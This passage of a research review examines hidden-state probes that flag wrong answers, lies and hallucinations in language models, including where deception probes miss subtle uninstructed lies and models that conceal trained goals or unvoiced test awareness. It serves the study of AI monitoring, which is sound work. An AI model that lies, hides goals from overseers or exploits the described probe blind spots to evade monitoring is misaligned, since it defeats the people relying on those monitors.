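Token probabilities show the same difference between early and late parts of a solution. Zhou and colleagues scored different parts of long solutions by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. Scores from the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions by difficulty about as well as scores from the whole solution, but scores from short openings were close to chance at telling right solutions from wrong ones to the same question. Scores from the final answer's tokens did better, with an average AUROC of 0.633.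 To save computation, the researchers used early scores to decide how many solutions to sample and late scores to weight the votes. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 solutions, and used 18% as many tokens.

The two kinds of probe also measure different things. A probe on a finished answer can use the model's assessment of that answer, whoever wrote it. Gekhman and colleagues relied on this to score correct answers that the model had never produced, running each one through the model as if the model had written it. If the probe performs well, that suggests the activations encode whether the answer is true, which is part of what the model knows. A probe on an unfinished attempt measures how likely the attempt is to succeed, which may depend on haste or luck as much as on knowledge. Bulut's null results are about forecasting success, so they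 don't conflict with the positive results of Gekhman and colleagues.

### What a within-question test needs

The first requirement is several attempts at each question, with mixed outcomes. If a model has a chance *p* of answering a question correctly, then the chance that *n* attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers to it is 18% with two attempts, 34% with four and 81% with sixteen. In practice there are often fewer of these mixed questions, because errors cluster on a few hard ones. In Kirin's GSM8K test, 94.6% of the answers were right. If every problem had been equally hard, four attempts at each would have given about 400 mixed problems out of 2,000. Only 93 were usable, partly because Kirin also had to leave out answers that stated a result too early. Bulut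 could use only 22 of 128 problems, even with 256 attempts at each.

Because of this requirement, a question that the model gets wrong every time contributes no pairs, so a within-question AUROC cannot measure how well a probe detects errors that the model makes consistently.

The right and wrong attempts should also not differ in trivial ways. Kirin used a probe to pick one of four finished answers to each puzzle. On 39 mixed puzzles, which had both right and wrong answers, the probe picked a right answer 34 times, where random choice would average 23. But a selector that used only features such as length and the presence of a final-answer line picked a right answer 35 times, because most groups of four included an answer with no readable conclusion. Kirin then sampled until every puzzle had four readable answers. On 32 new mixed puzzles, the probe was right 27 times and the simple selector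 24 times, where random choice would average 20.7. The probe's lead over the selector could be chance.

All attempts at a question must go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe can memorise the question's success rate, which inflates the pooled AUROC. It can also memorise that a particular answer to the question was wrong, which inflates the within-question AUROC too. Kirin reports making this kind of mistake in an earlier paper on the same model. That paper built several examples from each item and split them at random, so examples from the same item appeared in both sets.

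Finally, the confidence interval has to reflect the number of questions. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so ten of them carry much less information than ten answers to different questions. If answers to the same problem are as strongly correlated as the DeepSeek-R1 data suggest (about 0.75), a standard formula implies that Bulut's 1,024 pooled answers to 128 problems carry only about as much information as 164 independent ones. The usual solution is a bootstrap that draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, and recomputes the AUROC thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) combines such a bootstrap with held-out problems and a baseline that uses only the text, and measures how much the probe's score adds to that baseline.

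## Probes meant to detect lies and deception

Difficulty is less of a problem for deception probes than for correctness probes. To separate lies from mistakes, researchers usually start with questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to lie, which leaves out most of the hard questions. They also often pair an honest answer with a lie about the same question, so the probe can't use subject or difficulty to tell them apart.

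Chat models don't lie often enough on their own to provide the examples a probe needs, so researchers instruct them to deceive, assign them a character who would, or describe a situation in which lying would be useful. The honest examples use a different instruction, character or situation. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting whether the prompt called for deception, much as a correctness probe can succeed by detecting a question's subject.

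### Labels that come from the instruction

The best-known probes for detecting deception come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. For one probe, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues placed true scientific statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, then fitted a logistic regression to the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. The same statements appear under both labels, so the classes differ only in the instruction. They trained another probe on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

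Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on contrasting instructions, and these did well on strategic deception outside their training data, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. But *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) notes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge the probes may detect deception-related topics instead of deception. Such a probe would respond to text about fraud or secrets whether or not the speaker was lying, which would be a topic shortcut, though not one about difficulty.

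*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a formula for how well an instruction stands in for a lie. Suppose a model lies at a rate d₁ when told to be honest and d₂ when told to deceive, and the two instructions are equally common. Then "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree in a share

½ × [(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of cases. With rates of 2% and 80%, they agree 89% of the time. If the model always obeys, the two labels are identical, and no amount of such data can show which one a probe has learned. The paper also reports that probes could still tell the two instructions apart when the replies contained no answer at all, and therefore no lies.

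The paper's main experiment most clearly separates the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. The prompt states a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. For a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. However, it had twice as much training data and may only have detected a copy of the value in the prompt.

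### True and false answers under one persona

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on falsehoods that models produce while playing a character. They wrote prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five personas were from the present day (a flat-earther, for example), five from fiction and five from history. Each had about 100 yes-or-no questions that it would answer incorrectly. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, for example, a model said no as the assistant and yes as a conspiracy theorist. An automated check and a manual review left 1,486 questions, for a total of 8,916 answers.

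In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so every false answer comes after a persona prompt and every true one after the assistant prompt. A probe that detected only the prompt would have an AUROC of 1. In the second test, the true and false answers both follow the persona prompt, so the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.5.

The table gives the results for Llama, averaged over the 15 personas. The second row is an adaptation the researchers added, and the last row is their own probe.

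| Probe | What separates honest from deceptive training examples | AUROC, own prompts | AUROC, shared persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | true or false statement | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Facts in chat | the same, written as the assistant's reply | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Instructed honesty (Goldowsky-Dill) | instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Instructed honesty (Zou) | similar instructions, different fitting method | 0.92 | 0.82 |
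| Role-play | character with a motive for honesty or deception | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie | honest or deceptive instruction, then "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| DolusChat | truthful or dishonest reply to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Helpful AI | "yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Self-description | "Yes" or "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| New probe | true or false statement, partly against instructions | 0.98 | 0.98 |

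Most of the earlier probes score well in the first test. Under the shared prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe and one of the two instructed-honesty probes fall below chance, while the DolusChat probe, whose training pairs share a prompt, barely changes. Training data doesn't fully explain these differences, because the two instructed-honesty probes were trained on nearly the same text but scored 0.44 and 0.82. They differ in fitting method and in the layer they read.

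In the second test, the true answer follows a persona prompt, so the model would not have written it. That alone does not explain why the Did-You-Lie probe and the Goldowsky-Dill instructed-honesty probe failed. Von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the assistant prompt, where the model would not have written the false answer. The Did-You-Lie probe then scored 0.99 and the instructed-honesty probe 0.82.

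### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

Losing the prompt as a cue would lower a probe's score to 0.5, not to 0.33. As with the negated sentences, a probe that scores below chance must be following some property that accompanies falsehood in this data. Von Klinski and colleagues proposed three candidate properties and built a dataset for each, in which relying on that property always gives the wrong answer.

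- **Likelihood.** Honest answers are usually the ones a model finds more probable. In this dataset, the model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and its earlier answers in the conversation are mostly wrong. By the last question, the false answer is the more probable one in every pair.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The false answer matches her belief.
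- **Instruction compliance.** The prompt asks for the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Other examples swap the two formats.

Subject and difficulty play no part here, because each question has one true and one false answer. The scores below are again for Llama.

| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
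|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Facts in chat | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructed honesty (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Instructed honesty (Zou) | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Role-play | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Did-You-Lie | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Helpful AI | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Self-description | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

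On the compliance dataset, nearly every earlier probe ranks wrong sums in the required brackets above correct sums in the forbidden ones. Even the probes trained on plain facts do this, although their training data never contained an instruction that conflicted with the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to treat dishonesty as rule-breaking, which links the two in the activations. That seems plausible, but an answer in the forbidden format is presumably also improbable, so the correct sums in forbidden brackets may be less likely than the wrong sums they are compared with.

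Prompts in the likelihood dataset include the correct answer just before the model's reply ("Factual assessment: Yes"), so a probe could score 1.00 by detecting whether the reply matches that word.

The three properties only partly explain the persona results. The DolusChat probe has the worst compliance score, yet it does well under the shared persona prompt, where the true answer also goes against the prompt. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scores at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.17 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of other, undiscovered confounds.

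### Training against the instruction

Their own probe is trained on the same simple facts about cities and translations as the "facts in chat" probe, plus facts about chemical symbols. The training data also include questions with an instruction that forces a false answer. For example, the prompt may demand "No" to every question and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The model assigns more than 99% of the probability to the false reply that follows the instruction, so a probe that tracked compliance or likelihood instead of honesty would misclassify these examples.

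As the researchers say, it is therefore unsurprising that the new probe passes the compliance and likelihood tests. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contain no personas. Under the shared prompt, the AUROC rose from 0.89 with the "facts in chat" probe to 0.98 with the new probe on Llama, from 0.67 to 0.90 on Gemma 3, and from 0.22 to 0.99 on Gemma 4. Leaving out the chemical symbols made almost no difference on Llama, so the conflicting instructions probably account for most of the gain.

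The new probe is not the best in every case. On Gemma 3, the DolusChat probe scored 0.93 under the shared prompt, and the new probe scored only 0.69 for the persona of a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Every conversation has one question and one short answer, but when models drift into a persona in real use, they often do so over a long conversation.

The data also can't show whether the new probe tracks the model's belief or the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, but they dropped every question the assistant got wrong, so its belief and the truth always match in the remaining data. A test on questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would show which one the probe tracks.

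### Perfect transfer across subjects

Testing on held-out topics exposes many shortcuts in correctness probes, but it can't expose a shortcut in the prompt. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) collected honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A logistic regression trained on one subject separated lies from honest answers in another with an AUROC of 1.000, in all six pairings of training and test subject.

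Every lie in this experiment followed the same role-play template, which opens by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the template would also score 1.000 in all six combinations. Nyoma points this out and proposes training on one way of eliciting lies and testing on another. The probe scored at least 0.965 at every layer, which fits the template explanation, because information about wording is present from the first layers, while information about truth usually appears in later ones.

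Nyoma also reports an average AUROC of 0.821 when both the model family and the way of eliciting lies changed between training and testing. This is better evidence of a shared signal, but in the new tests, models were still prompted to deceive in only one of the two conditions.

The main measure in *Rift* needs no training labels. It takes the hidden states of all the tokens in a text and calculates how much of their variation lies outside the eight strongest directions:

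residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

where the σ values are the strengths of the directions, from largest to smallest. Nyoma fine-tuned one GPT-2 model to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and another to give the same wrong answers without ever learning the right ones. The first model's lies had a residual rank 2.1 to 2.3 times that of the second model's errors. This is a clever control for wrongness, but the trigger word appears only before the lies, so it could account for some of the difference.

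Longer texts also tend to have a higher residual rank, and the role-play prompts are longer than the direct questions. Nyoma therefore padded the direct questions to the same length, and the measure still identified the lie in all 20 pairs. But the padding was one short word repeated, which probably adds less variety to the hidden states than a real instruction of the same length.

### Lies without an instruction

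A monitor would mostly need to catch lies that nobody told the model to tell. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe on DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 scenarios in which a user asks a question related to sensitive information the assistant has. For this test, the models wrote their own truthful and deceptive answers. The probe's AUROC was 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B.

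Most of the deceptive answers came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive, but some came from prompts without one. The researchers separated the results for these two groups and compared each deceptive answer with the truthful answer to the same scenario. The table shows how often the deceptive answer got the higher deception score. "Own answers" means the probe learned from answers the model had written, and "dataset" means it learned from answers supplied with DolusChat.

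| Model | Lies without an instruction | Own answers | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 271 of 2,979 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 122 of 2,928 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The corresponding figures for lies the models were instructed to tell were 0.90 to 1.00. At its normal cut-off, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's.

The pooled AUROC hides this because uninstructed lies are rare in the data. A probe that ranked every instructed lie above every truthful answer but ranked the uninstructed lies at random would have a pooled AUROC of 1 − ½ × (271 / 2,979) = 0.95 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one, close to the published scores. As with page views and associated errors, the pooled score mostly reflects the larger group. The paired comparison rules out the scenario's topic as an explanation.

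It is less clear that the probe learned to detect the instruction. The DolusChat answers used for training come in pairs with the same prompt, so the instruction could not distinguish the answers in a pair. The instructed lies may just be more blatant. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the uninstructed ones as subtle, with omissions and euphemisms, and some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. In one example, both answers admit that shipments with hidden explosives passed through the system, and the probe gives both a score of 0.09. A language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human labels 86% of the time in a check on DolusChat answers, so some of the answers counted as missed lies may be mislabeled.

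Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, got a much better result with Llama-3.1-70B. The spontaneous scenarios contained an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and a language model judged which answers were deceptive. A probe trained on instructed deception separated spontaneous lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.918. A probe trained on spontaneous deception and tested on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.999.

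A probe could have predicted the label from the scenario alone, since some incentives are stronger than others. But a probe trained and tested on the activations at the end of the spontaneous prompts scored only 0.604, so most of the signal must come from the answers. The 0.918 is somewhat optimistic because it is the best of several combinations of tokens. Luikham also filtered the answers before using them, which may have removed the kind of borderline cases that make up much of the DolusChat failures. Together, the two studies suggest that probes trained on instructed lies can catch clear spontaneous lies and miss subtle ones, though nobody has tested this on a single dataset graded by subtlety.

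### Deciding what counts as a lie

All of these experiments need someone to label the lies, and whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical rule, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. This assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes.

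Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model prompted to say something false may not be lying. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was a mistake and not a lie. Levinstein and Herrmann had already discussed how hard it is to attribute beliefs to language models in their work testing truth probes on negated sentences.

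If a model treats an exchange as fiction, it may have no intention of deceiving anyone when it says something false. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Gemini answered falsely, but it also described its character's posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to come from real users, and most of the models found most of the MASK prompts implausible.

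Even a deliberately wrong answer may not be deceptive. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a question with a warning that the correct answer would enable serious harm, and told it to reply with a single letter. It often chose a wrong letter and then explained that the choice was deliberate. An automatic labeller that checked only the letter would label the answer a lie.

Researchers have labelled the same kind of text in opposite ways. Gupta and colleagues built a set of honest examples to test the Goldowsky-Dill probes for false alarms, including sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, translations of somebody else's lie, and a medieval peasant with the mistaken beliefs of the period. The probes often flagged these as deceptive, which Gupta and colleagues count as errors. Von Klinski and colleagues would count a medieval physician's false statement as a lie, because users see the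 same false content whatever the reason for it. A probe that flags every false statement made in character would fail under the first definition and pass under the second. Both definitions are reasonable, but they require different detectors, so readers need to know which one produced the labels to interpret a probe's score.

Smith and colleagues set a narrower target, strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. They distinguish it from reflexes, such as an opossum playing dead, which fools predators even though the opossum has no idea what they think. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To tell strategic deception from a reflex, a researcher has to vary the situation and check whether the model's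 behaviour changes with what its audience knows. Smith and colleagues also consider the easier target of known falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, but labelling these still requires knowing what the model believes.

When a model states its belief in written reasoning before it lies, that reasoning can serve as evidence of what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used such reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs of 13 models trained to assert the opposite of what they believe. Probes that had worked on instructed lies did much worse on these models. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that show up in that reasoning. Smith and colleagues had warned that labels taken from written reasoning can't show whether a detector works on deception that the model never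 puts into words.

More varied training data seems to help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained a probe on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples and tested it on seven of these models, which conceal a trained goal or piece of knowledge. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. But the test compares the models' denials with honest answers to separate control questions, so the lies and the honest answers are about different subjects. A probe that responded to questions about hidden goals could therefore score higher. Comparing each denial with an honest answer to the same question, from a model with nothing to conceal, would remove that advantage.

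## Using these probes to monitor what a model knows

A probe that measures difficulty can still be useful, depending on how a developer uses its score. A system can send hard questions to a stronger model, or sample more answers to them, using only an estimate of difficulty, because it makes that choice before there is an answer to judge. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that worked this way. But warning a reader that a particular claim is wrong requires information about that claim, and difficulty only indicates how often the model is wrong on similarly hard questions.

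### A monitor that knows only the subject

Suppose a developer turns the geography and history probe into a monitor that flags every answer scored below 0.5, which means every history answer. On the original 2,000 questions, it flags 700 of the 800 errors, along with 300 correct answers. The table shows how the same monitor performs when users ask a different mix of questions.

| Geography / history answers | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
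|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 700 of 800 | 300 of 1,200 | 0.81 |
| 1,800 / 200 | 140 of 320 | 60 of 1,680 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 / 0 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 1,800 | 0.50 |
| 0 / 2,000 | 1,400 of 1,400 | 600 of 600 | 0.50 |

The monitor misses every error in geography answers. It flags every history answer and cannot rank any of them above another, so a history student who sees the warning learns that such answers are wrong 70% of the time, but not which ones to check.

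The monitor does better if the system withholds the flagged answers. With equal numbers of questions on each topic, the accuracy of the remaining answers rises from 60% to 90%, though the system also withholds a quarter of the correct answers. A rule that withholds all history answers would achieve the same result without a probe, so the fair comparison for a probe used this way is with such a rule rather than with an unmonitored system.

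### Invented details in long answers

Most correctness probes score one short answer to one question. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* uses answers of several paragraphs that mix true and false details, which is closer to ordinary use. The researchers gave models prompts that call for many specific details, such as requests for biographies or references and questions about legal cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date, place and citation in the answers and labelled it as supported or not.

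A linear probe near the end of the network scores each token as the model writes it, and each name or date gets the score of its highest-scoring token. A stronger version also trains small added weights, called LoRA adapters, in the earlier layers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The baselines measure the model's uncertainty from its next-token predictions or from how much its repeated answers vary in meaning.

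| Test set | Best baseline, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | Errors the LoRA probe caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The training data contained no prompts from HealthBench or MATH, so the probes evidently don't depend on the subjects they were trained on. When linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B were trained only on the short questions in TriviaQA, they scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

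A probe that catches 72% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate can still give more false warnings than correct ones. If 10 of every 100 details are invented, it flags about 7 of those and 9 of the 90 true ones.

The uncertainty baselines show that the probe detects more than the model's hesitation over the next word. But the comparison lacks a text-only baseline, which could learn, for instance, that models invent citations more often than country names. A probe could also score better by detecting obscurity, because the researchers counted a detail as invented when the web search found too little information to decide. A real but little-known person could therefore be labelled a hallucination. In a check on passages with planted errors, the labelling caught 81% of 904 errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. A probe that relied on obscurity would tend to miss the confident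 errors that models make about famous people.

Long answers allow a better test because one answer often contains both true and invented details. Comparing only details from the same answer would hold the prompt and its difficulty fixed. The published AUROC barely reflects such comparisons, because nearly all pairs of details come from different answers. Computing separate within-answer scores for names, dates and citations would also hold the kind of detail fixed.

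Solution length may explain part of the 0.88 on MATH. Mathematical solutions contain few names to score, so the researchers used the highest score of any token in the solution. A longer solution has more chances to produce a high score, and wrong solutions may tend to be longer.

The researchers also used the probe to stop an answer as soon as any token's score passed a cut-off, and to reply "I don't know" instead. Without this monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Stricter cut-offs raised that accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use. Some of the gain in accuracy could have come from the probe detecting only difficulty, which is acceptable here because the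 system only has to decide whether to answer.

### Teaching a model to state the probe's score

Users of a commercial model usually cannot see its activations. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a probe to train the model to give better confidence estimates in words. The researchers trained a linear probe on TriviaQA to read the activations after the model's reasoning and just before its answer. They scored the model's own responses with the probe and replaced the confidence stated in each response with that score. They then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited responses, so the finished model can state its confidence without a probe.

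The main measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The table compares Qwen3-14B's original stated confidence with the probe's confidence.

| Questions | Accuracy | Error, stated confidence | Error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
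| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

A probe that had learned only the success rate on TriviaQA would have an error of about 0.46 on EntityQuestions (0.73 − 0.27), so this probe must respond to something that differs between the two sets. After fine-tuning, the model's stated confidence had an average error of 0.113 on the three new datasets, down from 0.542. A predictor based on reasoning length, number of hesitations, token probabilities and the original stated confidence had an error of 0.332, so the style of the reasoning is unlikely to explain the fine-tuned model's lower error.

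None of this rules out the possibility that the probe is learning difficulty, because a probe that detects only a question's subject can be perfectly calibrated. Xi and colleagues tested this by comparing answers to the same question. The within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. They conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions the model knows the answer to.

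They then used this finding in a second version of the method, which gave every response to a question the average probe score for that question and so discarded any information about the individual attempt. The error on new datasets fell further, from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen and from 0.140 to 0.089 for Ministral, so the attempt-level information did not help in stating a calibrated confidence. It remains unclear whether the question-level signal reflects stored facts or only cues such as the fame of a name, because the main comparisons include no predictor trained on the question's text.

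Teaching Qwen its measured success rate on each question did not work better than teaching it the probe's score, even though the measured rate estimates accuracy more closely. It left Qwen with an error of 0.227 on the new datasets. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily learn a score that comes from its own activations, whereas it has to memorise some of the variation in measured success rates.

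The method does poorly on answers that are consistently wrong. Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU, asking each multiple-choice question with its options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer in every order, the probe's score was still 0.67, and other measures of confidence were as high as 0.89. They conclude that neither the probe nor the fine-tuned model detects confident misconceptions.

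That conclusion requires comparing the misconceptions' scores with those of consistent right answers. Even a perfectly calibrated probe would give some wrong answers a score of 0.67, because a third of the answers with that score should be wrong. The probe would still give some warning of the misconceptions if consistent right answers averaged 0.9, but none if they also averaged 0.67.

### Reasoning that fails in different ways

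When a reasoning model gets a problem wrong, the best response depends on why. Another attempt may be enough, the model may need to return to an earlier step, or the problem may be too hard for it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* tests whether a correctness probe detects all three kinds of failure equally well.

The researchers gave hard mathematics problems to two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled 8 or 16 new continuations at regular points in each wrong attempt to estimate the chance of still reaching the right answer. They then trained a probe on the hidden states to predict whether the final answer was right. They counted a wrong attempt as missed if the probe scored it at 0.5 or higher at the end. The table gives the results for the larger model.

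| Type of failure | Chance of reaching the right answer | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | at most 10% throughout | about 80% |
| Single-step failure | above 10% at first, then at most 10% from some step onwards | 81% |
| Near miss | still above 10% at the last point checked | 47% |

The figure for capability gaps is surprising if the probe measures difficulty. The model almost never solves these problems, so a probe that tracked its success rate on each problem should give them scores near zero. This probe instead rated most of the wrong answers as more likely right than wrong. It may respond to signs that the model is still undecided, which would be more common in near misses, but the study did not test this. If it does, it has the same weakness as the confidence scores on MMLU, which also miss errors the model has settled on.

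The evaluation has several good controls. The researchers held out whole problems and compared the probe with a text baseline built on eleven features, such as the frequency of sentences that check earlier work. The probe's AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the text baseline on the larger model's attempts and 0.78 on the smaller model's. Both leads were below 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for crediting the hidden states.

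They also controlled for problem difficulty, the initial chance of success, the length of the attempt and the position of the answer. In the larger model, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a single-step failure than a near miss (95% interval 10.4 to 14.3). In the smaller model, the difference was 3.7 points. But the researchers did not measure how often the text baseline missed each type of failure, so the pattern may not be specific to activations. The overall AUROC also compares attempts at different problems, so the 0.81 could reflect difficulty.

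The misses depend on how the researchers trained the probe. Given a single-step failure and a near miss from the larger model, the original probe scored the single-step failure higher 76% of the time. A second probe that used the same hidden states, but was trained partly on the success rates of the sampled continuations, did so only 40% of the time. The two probes differ in several other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the gap. Still, a developer who wants to catch single-step failures has some reason to try training the probe differently before concluding that the activations lack the information.

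No single probe located the failing step better than a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through the attempt. The rule is hard to beat because these steps usually come late, with a median position 70% to 75% of the way through. A probe trained to find the step in the smaller model's attempts failed to beat the rule in all 10 runs. The labels rest on few sampled continuations, so they may be too noisy to show a small advantage.

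### Monitors at Anthropic

At least one large developer already runs monitors built on a model's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards this work because it worries that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team mainly targets misaligned behaviour rather than factual error.

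According to Lindsey, tools that translate internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses in production. They can catch problems that reading the outputs misses, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. More generally, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

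*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. One copy of the model being studied turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they checked their findings with other methods.

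This training uses no labels for truth, correctness or deception, so it avoids the confounds that such labels can introduce into a probe. But it doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. A description might be a plausible guess based on the conversation, much as a probe's score might depend on the subject of the question. Asking another model to guess what the first model is thinking from the conversation alone would provide a baseline, similar to the question-only predictors used for correctness probes.

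### Results to publish for each use

A monitor should be tested on traffic like the traffic it will monitor, because its scores can change a lot with the traffic. *Grounding Probes* reports F1, which combines the share of errors a monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Its best single probe scored 0.763 on answers from six models, where 35% of the answers contained unsupported claims, but only about 0.40 on the two models with error rates near 10%.

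Much of that fall occurs because F1 depends on how often the model is wrong. A monitor that catches 80% of errors and flags 15% of right answers has an F1 of 0.77 when 35% of answers are wrong, but only 0.51 when 10% are. The developer therefore needs to report the error rate, the cut-off, and the errors caught and false alarms at that cut-off. The table lists the other results each use requires.

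| Intended use | Results to publish |
|---|---|
| Sending questions to a stronger model or sampling more answers | Cost and accuracy compared with the best single model or setting, and with a router that reads only the question's text |
| Withholding doubtful answers | Errors avoided and right answers lost in each subject, compared with a rule that withholds whole subjects |
| Choosing among several answers | Within-question AUROC, and accuracy compared with a majority vote |
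| Stating a confidence | Calibration within each subject and on new datasets, and average confidence in consistent answers, with right and wrong ones reported separately |
| Flagging a claim in a long answer | AUROC within answers for each kind of detail, and errors caught for famous and obscure subjects |
| Retrying or repairing failed reasoning | Errors caught for each type of failure, and the share that a retry or repair fixes, compared with rules based on length and text |
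| Warning of a lie | AUROC for true and false answers to the same question under the same prompt, results for lies told without an instruction, and the definition of a lie behind the labels |

These breakdowns require a lot of labelled data. If a monitor catches 70% of errors, a developer needs about 320 independent errors to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points. In a subject where the model is wrong 5% of the time, finding that many errors means checking roughly 6,500 answers, or more if many of them are for the same questions.
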